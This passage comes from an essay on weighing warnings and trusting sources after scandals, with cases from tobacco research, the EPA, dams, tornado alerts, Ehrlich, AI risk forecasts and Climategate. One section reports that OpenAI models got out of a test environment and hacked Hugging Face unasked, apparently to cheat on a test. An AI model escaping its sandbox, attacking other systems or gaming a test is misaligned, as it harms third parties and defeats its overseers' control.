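In the 1980s the dispute moved to secondhand smoke. Its risk is much smaller than smoking's and harder to measure, so most readers had to rely on reviews of the research. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995, of which 39 (37 percent) concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful.

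Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39. The difference between the two groups of authors was enormous:

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| No known ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |

After adjusting for the reviews' quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that only industry ties predicted a conclusion of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported this as "88 times more likely", but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. Industry-affiliated authors were about 7 times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94 percent compared with 13 percent).

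If secondhand smoke is harmful, as later research indicates, these figures give industry-affiliated authors a 94 percent chance of calling it harmless. If it were harmless, they could have said so at most 100 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of such a review in favor of no harm is at most 1.07. For a review by authors without industry ties, the ratio could be as high as 7.5. The ten unaffiliated reviews that found no harm and the two industry-affiliated reviews that found harm deserved attention.

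Barnes and Bero could not tell whether money changed the authors' minds or the industry chose authors who already agreed with it. This makes little difference to a reader, since the sponsor largely determined the conclusion either way. A reader who only counted reviews would have thought that more than a third of the experts saw no danger. Readers at the time would have found it hard to do better than count, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them.

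### The Environmental Protection Agency's report

The side that warned about tobacco also had a scandal. In a report dated December 1992 and issued in January 1993, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen. It estimated that secondhand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers.

The agency reasoned partly from the facts that smoking causes lung cancer, secondhand smoke contains many of the same carcinogens, and nonsmokers absorb them. It also analyzed 30 studies of women who had never smoked, most of which compared the wives of smokers with the wives of nonsmokers. According to EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994), 24 of the 30 found a higher risk among smokers' wives, though only 9 of these results were statistically significant. In all 17 studies that reported how heavily the women were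 exposed, the most exposed women had a higher risk. Combining the 11 American studies, the agency estimated that marriage to a smoker raised a woman's risk of lung cancer by 19 percent.

Tobacco companies sued in June 1993, and in July 1998 a federal judge in North Carolina, William Osteen, ruled largely in their favor. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998), he made several serious criticisms:

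- The law under which EPA did the research required it to consult an advisory group that included industry representatives, and it never set one up.
- It had left out nearly half of the available studies, and there was evidence that it had "cherry picked" its data.
- It had changed its statistical method, without which it could not have shown a significant association.
- It had publicly committed itself to a conclusion before the research began.

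Osteen struck down the first six chapters, which contained the lung cancer findings, but left the chapters on respiratory disease in children standing. When EPA appealed, its head, Carol Browner, said in *PR Statement by Admin. Browner on Second Hand Tobacco Smoke* (1998) that the ruling was based on "procedural concerns regarding technical aspects" of the study. That was an understatement, because selecting data to fit a conclusion would affect the conclusion itself, unlike a procedural error such as failing to set up a committee.

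The statistical complaint was about the range of uncertainty around the estimate. Scientists usually give a 95 percent confidence interval, and they call an increase in risk statistically significant if the interval does not include zero. EPA gave a narrower 90 percent interval, which ran from 4 to 35 percent. *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, explains that this amounts to testing only for an increase in risk, not a decrease. The agency replied that nobody seriously expected diluted tobacco smoke to prevent cancer, and that it had used 90 percent intervals for other substances, such as radon and dioxin.

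The choice of standard made little difference, because the American result was borderline by either one. A rough conversion of the published figures gives a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 39 percent. Readers should not have relied much on that result alone, but EPA's case also included studies from seven other countries and what scientists knew about smokers.

The agency's omission of some studies is harder to excuse. It concentrated on married women who had never smoked because they provided the largest set of comparable data, and it mostly left out exposure at work and in childhood. That may have been sensible, but a critic could not easily tell it from picking the favorable studies. Neither the companies' interest in the case nor Fisher's fee made their criticisms wrong.

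An appeals court threw out Osteen's ruling in December 2002. Widener (2002) explained in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* that the report had no legal force, so the companies could not challenge it in court. The judges did not consider whether EPA had chosen its studies fairly, so their decision did not vindicate the agency's science. People who cite the 1998 ruling as proof that secondhand smoke is harmless often leave out the appeal.

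### How the estimate held up

The best check on the report is to compare its estimate with others. In 1986 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had put the increase in risk at 25 percent. Allan Hackshaw and colleagues estimated it at 24 percent in a 1997 analysis of 37 studies. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke* (2006) gave a range of 20 to 30 percent. *Lung cancer in never-smoking females*, a 2026 review, cites later analyses by Kim and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues, which were not limited to women married to smokers.

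| Estimate | Increase in lung cancer risk |
|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1986 | 25% |
| EPA, 1992 (American studies) | 19% |
| Hackshaw and colleagues, 1997 | 24% |
| U.S. Surgeon General, 2006 | 20–30% |
| Kim and colleagues | 13% in Western studies, 33% in Asian ones |
| Ni and colleagues | 40% |

EPA's estimate was lower than the one from 1986 and slightly below the Surgeon General's range, which makes it less likely that EPA manipulated its figures to exaggerate the danger. Its estimate of 3,000 deaths a year is also close to the figure of about 3,400 that California's environmental agency published in 2005.

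The size of the risk is still uncertain. A study that followed 76,304 American women found no significant increase overall, but an increase of 61 percent among those who had lived with smokers for at least 30 years, with a margin of error from zero to 158 percent. *Second-Hand Smoke Exposure and Risk of Lung Cancer Among Nonsmokers* (Elkefi, Zeinoun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed American studies and found a consistent link, with estimates ranging from a 5 percent increase in risk to a tripling. Many studies ask people who already have cancer to remember their exposure, and *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review in Environmental Tobacco Smoke Risk* describes this kind of evidence as relatively weak.

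### What to believe in 1998

In the summer of 1998, a careful reader should have trusted EPA less but remained fairly confident that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, because most of the case for that link did not depend on the agency. In 1986, years before EPA's report, the Surgeon General, the National Research Council and the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer had all concluded that secondhand smoke raised the risk.

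Suppose the reader was already 85 percent sure in 1992 because of those reviews and the research on smokers. If EPA's contribution had a likelihood ratio of 3, the report would have raised this to 94 percent. If the ruling convinced the reader that the ratio should be only 1.5, the belief should have fallen to 89 percent. If it convinced the reader that EPA's work was worthless, the belief should have returned to 85 percent, but no lower, because Osteen found no evidence that secondhand smoke was safe.

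Reason's *Risk Reassessment*, a magazine commentary on the ruling, predicted that skepticism about secondhand smoke would now be harder to dismiss. The ruling was a good reason to look for evidence from other sources. But a judge is an expert on whether an agency followed the law, not on epidemiology, so his criticisms of the statistics were mainly useful as a list of things to check.

The earlier reviews were not fully independent, because they drew on many of the same studies. Readers could use them to check EPA's analysis, but not to rule out errors in the studies themselves. The most worrying source of error was that some smokers tell researchers they have never smoked. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so this could make secondhand smoke look more dangerous than it is. In 1997, Hackshaw and colleagues found that this could not explain the whole increase in risk. Researchers might also have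 failed to publish studies that found no effect, but a 1994 search turned up only five of these, according to the U.S. Surgeon General.

A single study that found no effect should not have changed beliefs about the risk much. In Quillette's *Dogmatism Data and Public Health* (2023), an epidemiologist recalls seeing no clear link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer in his team's early data. The team drew no conclusion, because it had few cases and expected any effect to be small.

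The same caution applied to a large European study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact* reported that the tobacco industry had accused the World Health Organization of trying to suppress the study, and that the organization had accused the companies of misrepresenting it. When the study appeared that October, it estimated a 16 percent increase in risk for people married to smokers, with a 95 percent interval from a 7 percent decrease to a 44 percent increase. The industry could truthfully say that this was not statistically significant. But the interval included the National Research Council's estimate of 25 percent and EPA's estimate of 19 percent, so the study gave little reason to abandon either.

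## Failed predictions and false alarms

Readers could check EPA's estimate against later studies because secondhand smoke harms people every year. Many warnings instead concern a single event, such as a dam failure. The agency gave the dam above the town only a one in ten chance of a breach, which means the dam would probably hold even if the estimate was right. If the dam is still standing after twenty years, some residents will nevertheless say that the agency was wrong.

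### What a run of misses shows

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a forecaster is calibrated, about nine in ten of its 10 percent warnings should therefore be followed by no event.

Suppose the agency has given this warning about ten dams on different rivers, and all ten held. The agency may be calibrated, or it may habitually report 1 percent risks as 10 percent. If it is calibrated, the probability that no dam fails is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.35. If it inflates risks, the probability is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.90. So a record with no failures is about 2.6 times as probable if the agency inflates risks. The table compares this record with ones that include failures.

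| Dams that failed, out of ten | Probability if calibrated | Probability if inflating | What the record favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 | Inflating, by 2.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.09 | Calibrated, by 4.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.004 | Calibrated, by about 47 to 1 |

After ten misses, a resident who at first considered the two explanations equally likely should be 72 percent sure that the agency inflates its risk estimates. With no other information about the next dam, the resident should take a new 10 percent warning to mean about 3.5 percent, down from 5.5 percent before the misses. The agency loses only a modest amount of credibility because each miss favors inflation by just 1.1 to 1. A single dam failure would favor calibration by 10 to 1, so it would take about 24 misses to cancel it.

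A miss is far stronger evidence against a confident forecaster. If the agency had called a breach 90 percent likely and the dam held, that one result would be nine times as probable under a true risk of 10 percent as under one of 90 percent. Misses count for less when they have a common cause. If all ten dams could fail only in the same rare storm, and the storm never came, the ten misses would be little stronger evidence than one.

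Even a good forecaster may choose to raise many false alarms. If evacuating a town costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm in a flood, evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 5 percent. If the agency ordered evacuations at just that level, 19 out of 20 would be unnecessary. Calibration also isn't enough to make an agency useful. If one dam in ten fails, an agency that gives every dam a 10 percent chance of failure is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its warnings which dams to repair.

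### Warnings that are hard to score

Some warnings lead people to prevent the harm. If an agency warns that a dam could fail, the owner lowers the reservoir, and the dam holds, the outcome is almost no evidence about whether the warning was accurate, because even a weak dam would probably have held at the lower level. The agency should be judged on its forecast of what would happen if nobody acted, and the best evidence about that comes from similar dams where nobody did.

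In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. The consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong, even in Italy and other countries that had prepared much less, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, since those countries used a lot of software that foreign suppliers had already repaired.

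A warning with no deadline, such as that a dam will fail "eventually", can never be proved wrong, so whoever gave it deserves no credit for avoiding mistakes. Critics can also declare a warning wrong too early. If the dam has a 10 percent chance of failing over twenty years, spread evenly, it has a 97 percent chance of surviving the first five, so five years without a failure are only weak evidence against the warning.

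Warnings of human extinction are the hardest to judge by their record, because nobody would be left to record a success. A list of past extinction warnings will therefore contain only misses, however good the forecasters were. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that survival is still evidence, though some writers deny this because we could not have observed anything else. In the story, a prisoner is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. On this view, survival should be scored like any other outcome. It is strong evidence against someone who gave extinction a 90 percent chance by a date that has passed, and almost none against someone who gave it 1 percent.

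### Do people stop listening?

False alarms may also change how people respond to the next warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004, when roughly three quarters of tornado warnings were false alarms. They compared places where this share differed, adjusting for other influences on casualties. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. The natural explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter, but this can't be confirmed from casualty records.

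Later surveys had conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. But respondents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual ratios, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have influenced them. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found that the actual ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common reported taking more protective action. Respondents may misremember or exaggerate what they did, so these surveys make the casualty study's explanation less certain but don't refute the study.

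Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested in a laboratory how false alarms affect people's responses to warnings. Participants repeatedly decided, with advice from a computer, whether to pay to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Participants made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice when they were given the probability of frost. Someone who knows that the chance of frost is 30 percent has less reason to feel deceived when there is none.

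People can reasonably respond somewhat less to tornado warnings from an office with a higher false-alarm ratio, because a tornado is less likely to follow each warning. But if the ratio rises from 75 to 80 percent, the chance of a tornado after a warning falls only from 25 to 20 percent, which is little reason not to take shelter.

### Ehrlich's famines

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed several million. Ehrlich couldn't claim that his warning had prevented the other deaths, because he had written that they would happen despite any emergency programs.

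The famine prediction assumed that people starve if population grows faster than the food supply, and that farmers could not raise yields quickly enough. The second assumption was wrong. New varieties helped India increase its wheat harvest from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Norman Borlaug, who had bred the forerunners of these varieties, still accepted a version of the first assumption. He warned in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the gains would be short-lived unless population growth slowed. It has since slowed from about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s to less than 1 percent today.

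The failure of Ehrlich's prediction removed the reason for expecting mass starvation soon. It did not refute the claim that population cannot outgrow food forever, but that claim alone is not enough to predict when starvation would occur. People who defend a failed warning by saying that its mechanism is still sound often overlook how little they can predict from the mechanism without the discredited assumption.

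The economist Julian Simon thought scarcity would solve itself, because high prices lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich and two of Ehrlich's colleagues on the prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, with a notional $200 of each. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, the others would pay him. The world's population grew by about 800 million, but the prices fell, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

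The bet is weaker evidence about scarcity than its fame suggests. Metal prices over a single decade depend heavily on recessions and on accidents such as the 1985 collapse of an international tin cartel. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010) found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900. The loss is better evidence about Ehrlich's judgment, because he chose the metals himself and was eager to accept the bet. Together, the loss and the famine forecast are a good reason to discount his confidence about dates. The loss has little bearing on population warnings from people who reached their conclusions in other ways.

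### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky, who claimed that argument screens off authority, is also one of the two people most responsible for spreading concern about AI destroying humanity. By 2022 he was publicly calling this outcome almost certain. In response, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) argued that readers should defer to him no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

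Garfinkel thought two of Yudkowsky's predictions had fairly clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples were more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights, and not much computing power, to write an AI that could improve itself. AI has since advanced through enormous computing power and data. Garfinkel thought this fitted Hanson's side better. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps.

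Critics answered that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002, and that he had called the 2001 date "only a guess". A disowned forecast still belongs on the forecaster's record, but it matters whether he has learned from the mistake. Garfinkel had found no sign that Yudkowsky had applied the lesson to his AI forecasts. The critics also said that they agreed with Yudkowsky on some of the disputed examples, so a reader could not count these as errors without first settling the argument about AI.

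Another objection was that Garfinkel had selected the failures, and he admitted that his examples were cherry-picked. As with the agency's three soft soil samples, a reader needs to know how many other results there were, so the list can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. It is still some evidence of overconfidence, because even a thorough search of most people's pasts would not find a career built around a mistaken forecast of imminent extinction.

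Some critics thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. They argued that people can avoid bold failures by making no bold claims, and that Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before most experts did. That is a good reason to read his arguments, but Garfinkel was asking whether to adopt his probabilities. The exact number matters a lot for some decisions. For example, work to prevent a pandemic from causing extinction saves humanity only if AI doesn't cause extinction instead. A 5 percent risk from AI reduces the value of that work by a twentieth, while a 99 percent risk reduces it by a factor of 100.

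Garfinkel later conceded that he had not fully defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, though he still saw a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. If he is right, readers who thought doom was nearly certain because Yudkowsky said so should return to the probability that the arguments and other experts support. Garfinkel did not think that probability was close to zero, and he wrote in the same post that the risk deserved extremely serious attention.

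Events have since improved part of Yudkowsky's record. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) then used an AI model to assess safety writings from before 2015. The model rated Yudkowsky "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room". Although one model's reading of selected documents is a rough measure, the rating fits a forecaster who identifies dangers well but is bad at predicting when they will arrive.

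### "Too dangerous to release"

People who doubt new AI warnings often bring up GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to write deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers considered this a wise precaution, and others dismissed it. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No disaster followed the release, so the delay can't be the reason that none occurred.

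The warning is hard to score as a forecast because OpenAI gave no probability and said it was unsure whether withholding the model was the right decision, although headlines reduced this to "too dangerous to release". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) summarizes an essay about the episode by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Clark concluded that someone can have the right idea about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. By the time he wrote the essay, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

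In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Clark had moved to Anthropic by then, so the two companies' judgments were not entirely independent, and the false alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 was a small reason for doubt. But the evidence was much better the second time. The Decoder reports that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Software makers can test reported vulnerabilities, and the earlier false alarm is no reason to doubt the ones they confirm.

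John Thickstun also begins with GPT-2 in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, where he asks who benefits when OpenAI announces that its AI is dangerous. The question is fair, because investors may take the danger as a sign that the AI is powerful. But a company can exaggerate a fear about future misuse much more easily than a break-in at another company. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that experts and hacking benchmarks had already led people to expect that such models could carry out this kind of attack. The people who gave the direst warnings therefore deserve no special credit for predicting the ability. Their more distinctive prediction was that a model would choose to do something like this unasked, and these models did it to cheat on a test.

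Forecasts of calm should be treated the same way. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that evaluated models' hacking ability at Meta, wrote in August 2025 that GPT-5 marked a shift away from a period when major releases brought big technological surprises. Mythos appeared eight months later, so that forecast looks like a miss. In January 2026 he observed that attackers had not "yet" shown up to exploit companies' AI agents, which described the present and left the future open. That April he published a post titled *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*. The distinction between exploits and attacks is useful for scoring, because a warning about what a model can do may come true even if a warning about what criminals will do with it does not.

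### The skeptics' record

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock as saying that the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus has made predictions of his own. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and a little over three years later deep learning systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus could reply that he was writing about reliability, which shows why skeptics also need to say what they expect to happen and by when.

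In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. These forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, so their accuracy does not show who is right about the danger.

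In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to predict both near-term events and the chance of catastrophes by 2100. The institute later looked for a link between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

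On AI, the experts did less badly:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favors the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. It would be a mistake to multiply the four ratios, which would give about 65 to 1, because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Given these misses, skeptics who were calm mainly because they thought powerful AI was a long way off should now worry more. Skeptics who think that even very powerful AI would be easy to control have less reason to change their minds.

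The correlations between the accuracy of people's near-term forecasts and their views about long-run risks, including AI, were all close to zero. This may be partly because the test was weak. The groups differed little in accuracy, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, neither side of the debate about these risks can currently claim to have the better forecasters.

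More near-term results may not settle the matter either. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for the questions answerable by 2030 that would most change their minds, but they expected one of the best to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point. Waiting until 2100 might not help much more if no catastrophe happens, because that outcome is only about 1.25 times as probable on the skeptics' estimate as on the concerned group's.

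## Scandal in a research community: climate science after 2009

A resident who has lost confidence in the dam agency can ask other engineers about the dam. How strongly their agreement supports the agency's claims depends on what they share with the agency, such as data, methods or staff. Climate scientists faced this problem in the winter of 2009–10, when two institutions suffered separate embarrassments within about two months.

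### How doubt spreads from one source to others

Suppose three agencies have warned that the dam is weak. A resident who started at 10 percent gives each warning a likelihood ratio of 9, which is what the single-source model gave for an agency that is 80 percent likely to be reliable. If the agencies worked independently, the resident can multiply the ratios by the prior odds:

posterior odds = 9 × 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 81

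Odds of 81 to 1 are a probability of about 99 percent. If a scandal halves the resident's trust in one agency, that agency's ratio drops to 2.3, but the resident's belief falls only to about 95 percent. If the other two agencies merely repeated what the first had told them, the three warnings count as only one. The belief then starts at 50 percent, and the same scandal cuts it to about 21 percent.

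Sources are often only partly independent. Suppose the three agencies inspected the dam separately but used the same flood model, which has an 8 in 9 chance of being sound. If the model is sound, each agency is 90 percent likely to be reliable, and if it isn't, none of them is. Each agency on its own is then as trustworthy as before, since 8/9 of 90 percent is 80 percent. But the three warnings together bring the belief only to 86 percent, because a bad model would make all three worthless.

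| What the agencies share | Belief before the scandal | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 95% |
| A flood model, and the scandal halves the chance that it is sound | 86% | 42% |
| Everything, because two agencies repeat the first | 50% | 21% |

A scandal that revealed carelessness at one agency but cast no doubt on the shared model would lower the belief much less. If it halved that agency's own reliability, the belief would fall from 86 to 82 percent. After a scandal, it is therefore important to check whether the other sources also rely on what failed.

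People seem to understand this when told what the sources share, though in a real scandal nobody tells them. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2019), in *Reasoning about dissent*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants heard several experts agree and then learned that the experts had all attended the same school. Participants became less confident in both the claim and the experts, especially if the school was a bad one.

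### The emails

In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone posted online more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit compiles one of the main records of land temperatures. Its director, Phil Jones, and some of his colleagues had worked on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

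Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes some of the most damaging messages. In one, the writer asks why they should share data with someone "when your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". In another, the writer promises to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". The report cited both papers in the end.

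In the most famous email, from 1999, Jones mentions using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures inferred from the rings of certain trees in the far north, though many people assumed Jones was concealing a decline in global temperatures. Until about 1960 the growth of these trees had followed thermometer readings, but afterwards it fell behind while the thermometers showed warming. In a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones replaced the recent tree-ring values with thermometer readings.

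This misled readers about how reliably tree rings record past temperatures. If the rings don't show the recent warming, they may also fail to show warm periods in the Middle Ages, which makes them weaker evidence that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in a thousand years. But they have no bearing on whether the world has warmed since 1960, because that finding comes from thermometers. Researchers had described the problem with the tree rings in the journal *Nature* in 1998, so Jones was hiding it from the readers of one graph, not from other specialists.

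Whoever released the emails had chosen them from a much larger archive, and released about 5,000 more in 2011. As with the agency's three soft soil samples, readers saw a selection, but this time an opponent of the scientists had probably made it. That person would presumably have published any email in the archive about inventing temperatures.

### The glacier date

The second embarrassment was a sentence in the IPCC's 2007 report, which gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article. No peer-reviewed study supported it, and glaciers hundreds of meters thick cannot melt that fast. In late 2009, an Indian government paper questioned how quickly the glaciers were shrinking, and the IPCC's chairman,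 Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

*Climate scientists behaving badly?*, a University of Oxford series of ethics blog posts, argues that the real problem was that the IPCC had published such claims without a proper basis, not that they were false, since good evidence can also mislead. The distinction is useful because a failure to check sources might have happened anywhere in the report, whereas a false conclusion from sound research gives little reason to doubt an institution's other claims.

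The series lists several other alleged errors, but not all of the allegations were correct. A reader pointed out in the comments that the *Sunday Times* had retracted its story that the IPCC made an unsubstantiated claim about the Amazon rainforest. The IPCC did wrongly state that 55 percent of the Netherlands is below sea level. According to the blog Skeptical Science, the correct figure was 26 percent, with another 29 percent at risk of flooding from rivers, and the Dutch government accepted responsibility for supplying the wrong number.

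Two confirmed errors in a report of about 3,000 pages are remarkably few if critics found every error, but if they found only one in ten, the report contained about eighteen more. Critics had strong reasons to search, but they probably looked hardest at the alarming claims, so they may have missed errors that understated the danger.

Correcting the false date removed one reason to fear an imminent water shortage in Asia, but other evidence still showed that most of the glaciers were shrinking. In a 2019 assessment, the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development, an intergovernmental body in Kathmandu, projected that the wider Hindu Kush Himalaya region would lose at least a third of its glaciers by 2100 even if the world limited warming to 1.5°C.

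### Changes at the IPCC

In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro reported that August. It judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that the IPCC's authors had not carefully considered reviewers' critical comments on the glacier passage, and that the editors responsible had not made them do so. It also criticized the volume on the impacts of climate change for expressing high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them.

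Over the next two years the IPCC adopted many of the committee's recommendations. It set up an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors after publication. It also tightened its rules for using sources that were not peer-reviewed and gave authors new guidance on expressing uncertainty. These changes could not make the 2007 report more reliable, but they are a reason to trust later reports more, since several of them address the steps that had failed.

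### What the inquiries into the emails found

Three British inquiries examined the emails in 2010. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which reported in March, cleared Jones of wrongdoing and found the unit's research "untarnished" (Physics Today, *UK parliament confirms climate science, deplores secrecy*, 2010), but it criticized the university for tolerating a "culture of withholding information". The committee also called on climate scientists to publish their raw data and detailed methods (UK Parliament, *Climate science 'must become more transparent'*, 2010).

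A panel led by Lord Oxburgh, a former chairman of Shell's British company, then looked at the unit's scientific papers. It rejected allegations of deliberate misrepresentation but was surprised that the unit had not worked more closely with professional statisticians.

The longest inquiry was *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010). It found that the scientists' rigor and honesty were not in doubt and that nothing they had done undermined the IPCC's conclusions. But it also found a consistent pattern of insufficient openness and called the 1999 graph misleading. The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest' by report* reports that both the scientists and their university had not embraced the spirit of the Freedom of Information Act.

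Critics did not trust these verdicts. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a think tank that opposes mainstream climate policy, Montford argued that the inquiries were hurried and not independent enough. One complaint was that the unit could suggest which of its papers the Oxburgh panel should read. The Register (2010) objected that the Russell review took evidence from leading academics but did not invite the people the scientists had criticized in their emails.

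These objections are reasonable because the university set up both the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries and stood to gain from being cleared. The inquiries' favorable findings are therefore weaker evidence than a hostile panel's would have been. For the same reason, their criticisms of the university are more convincing.

One of the Russell team's findings requires little trust, because anyone competent who suspected a cover-up could repeat the work. The team downloaded temperature records from public sources and wrote its own program to analyze them. This took less than two days and required no information from the unit. The results were similar to those of other analyses.

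The secrecy was a failing, but it was weak evidence that the scientists had something to hide. In July 2009 the unit received dozens of information requests within a few days, many from readers of a critical blog. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* (Biddle, Kidd and Leuschner, 2017) argues that some kinds of criticism can create conditions in which researchers develop intellectual vices. Suppose 90 percent of researchers with a serious flaw to hide would refuse to give data to hostile critics, and 60 percent of those with nothing to hide would also refuse. A refusal is then 1.5 times as likely from researchers hiding a flaw, so someone who put the chance of a flaw at 10 percent should raise it to 14 percent.

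The Commons committee counted it in Jones's favor that other climate scientists commonly withheld data and computer code, as Hot Topic's *Jones and CRU exonerated by parliamentary inquiry* reports. This makes his behavior less suspicious, but it was also a reason to doubt the whole field slightly more, because outsiders had been able to check less of its work than people might have assumed. The university responded, and by January 2011 it was hiring staff to build a public catalog of its temperature data, according to Carbon Brief's *'Time to move on'* (2011).

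### A check begun by a critic

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticized the "hide the decline" graph in public lectures. In 2010 he assembled a team, Berkeley Earth, to reconstruct land temperatures from scratch. Its funders included a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist known for financing opponents of climate policy. Anthony Watts, a blogger who argued that badly placed weather stations exaggerated the warming, said in advance that he would accept whatever the team found.

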